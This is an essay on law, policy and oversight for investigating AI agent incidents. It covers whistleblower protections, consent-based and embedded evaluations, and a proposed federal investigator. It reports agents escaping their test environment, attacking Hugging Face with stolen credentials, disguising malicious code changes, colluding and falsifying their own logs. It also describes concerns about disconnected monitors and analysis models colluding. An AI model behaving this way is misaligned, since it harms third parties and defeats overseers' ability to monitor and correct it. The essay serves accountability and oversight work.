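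Whatever OpenAI's motive was, its staff now have reason to be cautious. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues ask the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would protect OpenAI's secrets better than unwritten norms do, and would give employees something to cite when the company's view of those norms changes. Korbak and colleagues also ask OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and to honour its promise to place outside auditors inside the company.

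### What secrecy is for

Companies have good reasons to keep much of this information secret. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Free Press Journal reports the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of planting it. A developer in that position has to investigate suspected leaks, and may have to ask innocent people intrusive questions. AsiaOne also reports that some staff had been raising concerns about OpenAI's security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, so the company may need both tighter secrecy and more attention to its internal critics.

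As with companies' own reports, security and the risk of model theft are reasons to keep a transcript of an AI agent's actions from the public, but not from an official who can keep it safe. Privacy is also a concern if the transcript contains a customer's conversations. An employee can often remove the names before disclosing it, but should not have to delete evidence that shows whom the agent harmed.

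Competition is harder to deal with, as the Astra dispute illustrates. If a new design makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, the details of the design are a trade secret, but the public has an interest in knowing that monitoring has become harder. A company can usually disclose how much harder the model has become to monitor without explaining how it built the model. Sometimes, though, outside experts may need to understand the design to judge whether the problem can be fixed. A regulator with technical staff could examine the design in confidence. Cross-company work like Balesni's is especially delicate because a rival company could not do the same.

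Several of the proposed exceptions are defensible despite these reasons. Protecting vested equity reveals no secrets, and neither does letting former staff criticise their employer using public information. Banning agreements that discourage reports to officials creates some risk that the government will leak a company's secrets, but companies already accept that risk when they report incidents themselves. The reasons count most against the "Right to Warn" letter's exception for public disclosure, because criminals and competitors could read what is disclosed. That exception would be easier to defend if it covered the fact that an incident happened and what the company did about it, but excluded working attack methods, users' data and model designs.

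### An engineer with transcripts

Suppose an infrastructure engineer in California works for a large frontier developer and has signed a standard NDA. The engineer reads logs as part of the job and finds transcripts of an agent that has been running on another company's server for three days. The monitors have not raised an alert, and the engineer's manager promises to look into it next week.

**The board.** Telling a director does not normally breach an NDA, because directors are part of the company that owns the information. An internal policy might still restrict the transcripts to a particular team, so it would be safer for the engineer to describe them than to forward them. SB 53 protects reports to a person with authority over the employee, which probably includes a director. To be protected, the report must concern a violation of law, or the engineer must be a covered employee reporting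 a catastrophic danger. The anonymous channel would hide the engineer's name, but the company only has to pass reports from it to the directors once a quarter.

A board that listens to a warning can order a shutdown faster than any official can. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives warning them about security in testing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to proceed quickly for the company to release its models on time. Such an email at least leaves a dated record of what the leaders knew, which matters under laws whose deadlines depend on when a company discovers an incident.

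The engineer has the most protection when reporting to the state Attorney General. An agent on somebody else's server suggests unauthorised access to a computer, which an engineer can reasonably suspect is a crime. California law then forbids the company to retaliate, and the federal immunity shields the engineer from a trade-secret claim as long as they report in confidence and solely to disclose the suspected crime. They could show the transcripts to a lawyer first under the same conditions. The immunity does not cover unlawful access, so borrowing a colleague's password to collect more transcripts could leave them unprotected.

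The engineer's position would be much weaker if the agent had stayed on the developer's own servers. There might then be no violation to report, and the engineer would have to rely on being a covered employee and on the danger being catastrophic. The trade-secret immunity would not clearly apply. The engineer could argue that SB 53 forbids the company from using the NDA or a lawsuit to punish a protected report, but the statute is new and courts have had little chance to interpret it.

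A contracted evaluator such as METR may already be working inside the company, and its staff could recognise an escape within minutes. The engineer can show it such transcripts without breaking a promise if its contract lets employees do so, but may breach the NDA if the contract covers only a different model or period. SB 53 does not list evaluators as recipients, and the federal immunity usually does not apply either, because it covers disclosures to officials and lawyers. As Korbak's account shows, an employee may believe that talking to the evaluator is their job and learn otherwise only when the company dismisses them. Even if the engineer is allowed to talk, the evaluator may be unable to publish what it learns, because the company can often redact non-public information from its report.

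A company could remove most of this uncertainty by stating in the evaluator's contract, and in its own policy, that any employee may bring evidence of an agent incident to the evaluator. The evaluator would still be bound by confidentiality, so the company would give up very little secrecy.

If the engineer gave the transcripts to a journalist, this would breach the NDA and could lead to a trade-secret claim, and no American whistleblower law would stop the company from firing the engineer. The protections for newspapers that publish leaked material do not generally extend to the employee who leaked it. Under EU law, the engineer might qualify for protection without going to an authority first, because an agent still running on a stranger's server is a fair example of imminent danger. A Californian engineer would have to hope that the company shared the view of the people who signed the "Right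 to Warn" letter, or that bad publicity made it back down, as in Kokotajlo's case.

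## External investigations carried out with the company's consent

An evaluator that learns of an agent incident can do only what its agreement with the company allows. METR and similar groups have no legal right to enter a frontier developer's offices or read its transcripts. They investigate with the company's consent, which covers their access, the scope of their work and the terms on which they publish. Most such investigations are independent only in some respects, though developers usually call them independent.

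### Five parts of independence

For any investigation by consent, it helps to ask five questions:

- Who sets the scope, meaning the events, dates and models that the investigators may examine?
- Who selects the data?
- Who pays?
- Who can redact the report, and on what grounds?
- Who decides whether and when to publish it?

Independence in one respect doesn't make up for a lack of it in another. Investigators who take no money from the company may still see only the transcripts it picked. A company that controls the scope of the investigation may never need to use its contractual right to redact non-public information from the report. It makes sense to judge an arrangement by what the company could have done if it had disliked the findings, because a company that behaved well once may not do so again.

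### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed on the terms of an outside investigation on 29 July 2026, eight days after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

The parties agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking, had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and a copy of the agents' main message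 board.

The scores below are a judgement based on the terms that METR published with the findings.

| Part | What happened | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Both sides agreed on the questions; OpenAI set the dates | Low |
| Data | OpenAI supplied all of it; the investigators asked for more and tested it for gaps | Medium |
| Money | No payment, but about $400,000 of free credits for using OpenAI's models | High, apart from the credits |
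| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Low |
| Publication | The investigators published their own report after OpenAI had reviewed it | Medium |

The investigators' handling of the data is the most reassuring part of the investigation. On their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A company could use such a search to leave out awkward material, or miss some by accident. When the investigators wrote in a draft that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the selection rule was simply to include any ExploitGym run from the relevant week that mentioned the message board.

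The investigators checked the new set themselves by drawing a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. They still had to know what to request, because they could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

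They also could not run the research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same thing again.

OpenAI could have used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence, since nearly everything in a company's transcripts is non-public. It used the right more sparingly. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype. According to METR, the report mentions any other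 redactions that were important to its conclusions.

The judgment of whether an agent knowingly went beyond its task can depend on a few words in its chain of thought. If those words are paraphrased, readers have to trust somebody else's interpretation of them.

OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. OpenAI drew on their work for its own report, which came out the same day as theirs, but the investigators did not get to see or comment on OpenAI's report beforehand. Their job did not include checking OpenAI's claims.

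### What was out of scope

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to its Artifactory server that day, but the agreement did not let the investigators confirm that this was the first time. Almost all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

The investigation did not cover the unsanctioned message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. METR and Redwood made clear that it also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problems. The investigators therefore had no mandate to find out why on-call staff let the agents carry on in June, or who decided to resume testing on 7 July, and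 their report on the agents' actions contains little about what OpenAI's managers did.

The day before the agreement, METR published a post on how outsiders could investigate an agent's tendencies after an incident. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI investigation closely resemble questions in that post, so OpenAI did not come up with them entirely on its own. But the agreement left out the three topics from the post that are most relevant to future incidents: whether the misbehaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

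Three investigators with six days could not have answered every question about an attack by hundreds of agents, and a narrow inquiry can reach firmer conclusions than a broad one. The lack of time is a weaker reason for excluding the company's own conduct, because other investigators could have examined it.

The choice of dates also made the evidence inside the period harder to trust. By 19 July, agents had administrator permissions on the cluster that ran the message board, so they could have changed or deleted older messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators thought this unlikely, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from those days.

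### Using OpenAI's model to investigate OpenAI's agents

To read every transcript in six days, the three investigators would each have had to read about 72 a day. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, so they could not have read them all. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR considers this a serious limitation of its findings.

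One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators caught these errors, some only after a while, and expect that they missed others.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the first write-up might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no evidence that either analysis agent was misleading them on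 purpose.

The investigators could not rule it out, though. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model they were using to examine the agents' conduct. They acknowledged that reading about colluding agents might even have made an analysis agent more likely to collude.

OpenAI supplied the evidence, the model that read it and the computing power to run that model, which could have affected the findings even if OpenAI did not interfere. A model from another developer would have had different blind spots, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a competitor's model read its transcripts. An open model running on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem. Hugging Face had used an open model to study the same attack from its side. Even a weaker model could have reread a random sample of transcripts, and the investigators could then have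 looked at the cases where the two models disagreed.

METR defends its use of AI by saying that the work would have been impossible without it in the time available, which is clearly true. More time would have helped, as would a larger team that could read more of the important transcripts itself.

### Did OpenAI control the inquiry?

A critic can make a strong case that OpenAI controlled the investigation. OpenAI decided to have one, and it let investigators examine an attack that the victim had already announced. It set the dates, excluded its own conduct, supplied the data and the analyst, and reviewed the text. It could also have declined to invite the investigators back.

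Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a similar argument about METR's work at another developer, objecting that METR is too small, has no authority the company cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

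The comparison with accounting is a fair warning, but few people can interpret a frontier model's transcripts, and many of them know one another. Excluding everyone with friends at an AI company might leave nobody competent to do the work. A more practical rule would exclude people with close personal or financial ties to the team under investigation and require everyone else to disclose any weaker ties.

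METR takes a much more favourable view of the OpenAI investigation. It stresses that OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way, answered their questions openly and handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR calls this "an excellent precedent". Some of the published findings were unfavourable to OpenAI. They contradicted its first explanation of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face, and they showed that some agents had falsified records of their own actions.

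In a footnote, though, METR concedes that its investigators were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. The investigators stand by their substantive conclusions, but write that this awareness affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, which helps the critics' case.

METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and its concern was reasonable. The public may be worse off if a harsh sentence in one report means that no developer allows another investigation. But readers can't tell which judgement calls the concern affected, or whether a blunter investigator would have called some findings more serious. Refusing payment doesn't solve the problem, because METR's work depends on access that only the companies can give. Every organisation that hopes to be invited back has the same incentive. That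 incentive would be weaker if investigators had a right to return, as they would under proposals for an investigator with legal powers.

On balance, the critics are right about how much power OpenAI had, but there is little sign that OpenAI used it to suppress the main findings. The report is good evidence about the agents between 7 and 13 July, but it gives the public very little information about how well OpenAI handled them.

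### METR at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Their role would include reporting incidents and checking that the company kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give METR this access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive information, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication.

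Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The company also says evaluators should not own shares in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition fairly well, since it takes no payment, but operational independence is harder to achieve for evaluators who use Anthropic's desks and computers.

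METR had already been working inside Anthropic since 12 August on a different question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks, or roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 at OpenAI. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It again accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data.

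The extra time and access did not give the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

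Anthropic's reason is serious. A detailed account of how one company has doubled its rate of progress could help others do the same, so a safety evaluator has reason not to publish it. A transcript of a break-in usually contains less information of that kind, and in the Hugging Face case the victim had already published its own account. This may explain why a six-day investigation at OpenAI produced a more detailed public record than an eleven-week one at Anthropic.

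But because of the redactions, readers can't check the verdict. That would matter less if experts had settled methods for reaching such verdicts. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, made a broader version of this point in a personal capacity before the assessment came out. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because they don't make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An accountant can give a short verdict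 on a company's books because the profession has long had rules for what the verdict means. Researchers need to see the underlying evidence to develop agreed methods for AI.

METR's access still gave the public information missing from Anthropic's published documents. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version read by METR, the company was less certain and considered a larger speed-up plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could have tried to keep the private wording confidential, so it deserves some credit for letting METR make the comparison.

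In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This disagreement is evidence against Gyges's suggestion that METR cannot act independently at all. Gyges's point about authority remains, because METR cannot make Anthropic act on the disagreements it publishes.

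### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside evaluators used to test models mostly when they were finished and about to go on sale. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing a finished model. An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months and can, in principle, examine these monitors and procedures as well as the earlier stages of development.

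Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Transluce will assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

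Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That seems right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it does not replace an investigation meant to inform the public.

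Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that will give Transluce staff six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of OpenAI's models, at least one of which is for internal use only. They can also see selected alignment tests, transcripts from earlier runs and safety documents. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

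Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. The table compares these terms with those of the two earlier investigations.

| Investigation | Team and time | What the company can keep out of the report | What the investigators can disclose about the limits |
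|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Three people, six days | Any non-public information | Scope and terms; most important redactions |
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Any non-public information | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request other redactions | Refused requests; whether restrictions affected conclusions |
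| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refused confirmations affected conclusions |

Unless investigators have a right to disclose the limits of their investigation, readers can't distinguish a report from which the company removed the worst evidence from a report on a company with nothing to hide. The right also gives investigators some leverage, as the extra transcripts at OpenAI showed. But while a warning about missing evidence gives readers a reason to be less confident, they still can't tell whether that evidence would make the company look better or worse.

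The most damaging restriction for anyone interested in loss of control is in Transluce's agreement, which bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders are least likely to discover these models' misbehaviour by other means. If the same rule had applied to METR and Redwood's work in the summer, they could not have published their findings about the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can put pressure on OpenAI's managers but is part of the organisation being assessed.

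Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee, which is independent of OpenAI's executives. This is better than leaving the final decision to the manager whose work is under review. An arbitrator from outside OpenAI would be better still.

Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, create a different obstacle, because Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but some facts are undocumented, and OpenAI can decline to confirm them. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined. Employees also have to be willing to talk, and OpenAI's dismissal in October of staff who had dealt with outside evaluators may have made them more careful.

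The new METR agreement improves on the July agreement in scope. METR can set its own priorities and choose its own searches and experiments, but only within one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. It can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed, including ones nobody has thought to ask about. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitors.

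Before OpenAI announced these agreements, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. None of the published terms described here requires a company to stop training or change a safeguard because an assessor tells it to.

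### The White House accord

The leaders of six AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic describes the audit commitment as a pledge to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

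A promise to partner with an independent auditor leaves most of the conditions for independence unspecified. A company could choose the questions, select the documents the auditor sees, pay the auditor and keep the report private, and still claim to have kept its promise. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If they do fulfill it, an audit can count even when the auditor is not allowed to publish anything about models that the company uses only internally.

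The accord may still do some good. It gives all six companies a reason to let outsiders investigate, so a company that does so is less likely to be the only one with embarrassing findings. Because the accord is a public promise, journalists and members of Congress could also ask each company who its auditor is, which requests for access it refused and what it redacted. A company could answer these questions without revealing trade secrets.

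Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation. Until Congress passes it, a company that disagrees with its auditor can end the arrangement without a court penalizing it for breaking the accord.

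## Investigations with legal powers

Investigators with compulsory powers can compel a company to provide documents, testimony and access to its systems. Legislatures, prosecutors and many regulators have some of these powers. Several of them took an interest in the agent incidents of 2026, but as of early December none appears to have published findings about how a frontier developer handled its agents.

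### What compulsion adds

OpenAI chose the period that METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered, and supplied all the transcripts. With a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence or testify, the investigators could have demanded everything since mid-May, when the agents began leaving one another notes. A court would have settled any dispute over scope.

Investigators who demand documents get only the records that exist and that they knew to request. Testimony can fill some of the gaps. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report that an agent had left notes inside OpenAI's infrastructure, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's constraints. One source also described earlier tests in which monitoring systems had become disconnected. Reuters could not establish whether any of this was linked to the attack.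 An investigator who could question OpenAI's staff under oath might have found out, and might also have learned whether a person or an agent had disconnected the monitors. Employees are safer answering a subpoena than volunteering information, because a confidentiality agreement does not excuse anyone from giving evidence that the law requires.

Investigators with legal powers can also stop a company from deleting records, run the model that misbehaved, and publish their findings after hearing the company's objections. The company can argue that a passage reveals a trade secret, but it cannot block publication.

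The prospect of legal compulsion may be enough to persuade a company to cooperate. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web. The EU's AI Office could not fine a company for refusing at the time, but it has been able to since 2 August. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin points out that a company now risks a fine for withholding information, giving misleading answers or blocking a model evaluation, even if it has broken no other rule.

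### The proposal for a federal investigator

In the Guardian on 8 September 2026, Arnold and Llerena called for a US federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The new body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would investigate only when clear triggers were met and stay within the incident in question. Congress would protect some confidential information by statute and give one agency priority, so that companies did not face several investigations of the same event. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes the proposal at length.

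Arnold and Llerena note that several state attorneys general were interested in the attack on Hugging Face. But they argue that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to establish the technical facts and examine what OpenAI did. As far as they knew, everyone who had investigated had done so with OpenAI's consent. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and safety leaders had already asked the administration for an independent investigation.

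Investigators can only look into incidents they know about. At a panel discussion described by LawAI, Arnold therefore asked for both mandatory incident reporting and investigative powers, along with more visibility into models that companies use internally.

### How the NTSB works

The NTSB investigates civil aviation accidents as a matter of course. It has more discretion over railway, road, ship and pipeline accidents. According to the website PolicyRisk, it selects these cases by severity, importance for safety and potential to improve the wider system. It also investigates near misses. After two airliners nearly collided at New York's JFK airport in 2023, it subpoenaed the American Airlines crew and gave the pilots seven days to respond (Walsh, *NTSB Subpoenas American Crew Involved in Near-Collision at JFK*).

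*Chapter 11* of Title 49 of the US Code lets the board hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and subpoena evidence. Airlines must preserve wreckage and records from the time of the accident, even before an investigator asks for them.

The board can name an airline, a manufacturer or a union as a "party" to the investigation, and the party's technical staff then help to establish the facts. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them. They can propose findings, but the board writes the conclusions. This arrangement would suit AI incidents because OpenAI's engineers understand their own test environment better than officials would. But those engineers would also have a reason to steer the investigation away from their employer's mistakes, just as an aircraft manufacturer's engineers have a reason to steer one towards pilot error.

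The board determines the probable cause of an accident, not who should pay for it. US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages, which makes companies less afraid to cooperate. Victims can still sue and use other evidence to prove the same facts. But according to Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*, they cannot access the wreckage, maintenance records or recorder data until the board has finished, and a finding of probable cause may take years.

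The NTSB publishes its final reports, and the companies involved cannot stop it. But it cannot make rules. It sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation safety and sometimes rejects them. Keeping the two agencies separate is useful because a crash may be partly the FAA's fault.

An American AI investigator would have no equivalent of the FAA to send its recommendations to. It could address them to Congress, the states and the companies, and rely on publicity to get them adopted. It would also have to work faster. Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but a developer may replace a model within months, so a finding that took two years would mostly describe a system no longer in use. Early factual reports, which the NTSB also publishes, would therefore matter more than the final report.

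### Where the analogy fails

METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, whereas plane crash investigators usually have one aircraft and a few recorders. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the analysis took an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits, or about $300 per transcript. A federal agency could afford several times as much and could pay for a second developer's model to check the first, but it would still depend on AI to do most of the reading.

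AI evidence is also much easier to alter than wreckage, as OpenAI's agents showed when they falsified their own logs. Aviation has a milder version of this problem, because cockpit voice recorders record over old sound. Walsh reports that the JFK case exposed the recorders' limits, and that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, urged that new aircraft carry recorders that hold at least 25 hours of sound. The equivalent for AI would be a log that agents can add to but cannot change or delete.

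Part of the evidence may be the model itself, such as the prototype that METR and Redwood were unable to test. In principle, a model is better evidence than a crashed plane, because investigators can run an exact copy thousands of times and change one condition at a time. But they would need the same tools, instructions and settings as in the original incident, and an environment that the model could not escape. Reproducing the behaviour of about 1,200 agents that influenced one another would be even harder.

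Few experts are also independent of the companies. By statute, public members of an NTSB special board of inquiry cannot have a financial interest in any aviation enterprise involved in the accident. A similar rule for AI would reasonably exclude anyone who owned shares in the developer, but that would rule out many former employees. Congress would have to decide whether free use of a company's models counted as a financial interest. If it did, METR would have to find another way to pay for its analysis.

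### A preservation order for the Hugging Face attack

Ezell and colleagues' *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* is a good starting point for deciding which records a company should keep. It sorts them into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used. It recommends that developers keep logs for longer when an incident needs more investigation, and that investigators of severe incidents get secure access to the same version of the model in the same runtime environment.

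Their list covers the evidence needed to explain why an agent failed. To find out how the company responded, an investigator also needs alerts, messages between staff and records of decisions. The table combines both kinds of evidence in a hypothetical order to OpenAI dated 21 July 2026, the day the company admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The order covers everything from 1 May until the investigator lifts it.

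| What OpenAI must keep | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Prompts, written reasoning, actions and timestamps from all ExploitGym runs, and from any other run whose agents used a message board | How the behaviour developed before the attack |
| Every copy and backup of the message boards, with their edit histories | Whether agents changed or deleted messages |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype in the exact versions used, with decryption keys and settings such as random seeds | Whether the agents would do it again, and under what conditions |
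| Change logs, training data and scoring rules for both models | Whether training had encouraged the behaviour |
| The code that connected the models to their tools, and the configuration of the test environment | How the agents got out |
| Network logs, lists of credentials used, tool errors, and files that agents stored in outside accounts | Which other systems the agents reached |
| Monitoring alerts, the monitors' settings, and records of who opened each alert | What OpenAI's staff could have known, and when |
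| Messages and minutes about the sightings in May, the alert of 27 June and the decision to resume testing on 7 July | Who let the tests continue, and why |

The order would also require OpenAI to turn off automatic deletion and store copies where no agent could alter them. OpenAI would give the investigator a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Hugging Face, JFrog, Modal Labs and any cloud provider would receive orders for their logs, so that the investigator could compare OpenAI's records with ones it did not control.

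The agents were working on OpenAI's own tests, so customer privacy, the usual reason for deleting transcripts quickly, would hardly have been an issue.

### What the order would and would not have changed

The order, together with the power to inspect these records, would have removed most of the limits that OpenAI set in July. The investigators could have checked whether a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June. They could have read the agents' message boards back to May and found out why testing resumed on 7 July. They could have run the prototype under supervision, or at least asked a court to decide whether that was too dangerous. They would also have had less reason to worry that a harsh report would keep them from being invited again.

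*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) called the new details about the attack scary but the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Legal powers would not have removed all of those limits. If agents had tampered with the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, an order issued the next day could not have recovered the original. A duty to preserve evidence that begins automatically, as it does for airlines, would work better. It could start with the first credible alert, which here would have been 27 June at the latest.

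Legal powers also cannot make a model's reasoning readable. Senator Richard Blumenthal's September letter to OpenAI, reproduced in his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, cites safety researchers' warnings that design changes in GPT-6 Astra could make similar future investigations harder. An investigator can demand every word an agent wrote, but will learn less from the transcript if the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

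### What the EU has done with its powers

The EU has the strongest powers that any authority has so far directed at these incidents. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with the two companies on 31 July. Two days later, the AI Office began enforcing rules that cover loss of control among other risks, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

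The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then.

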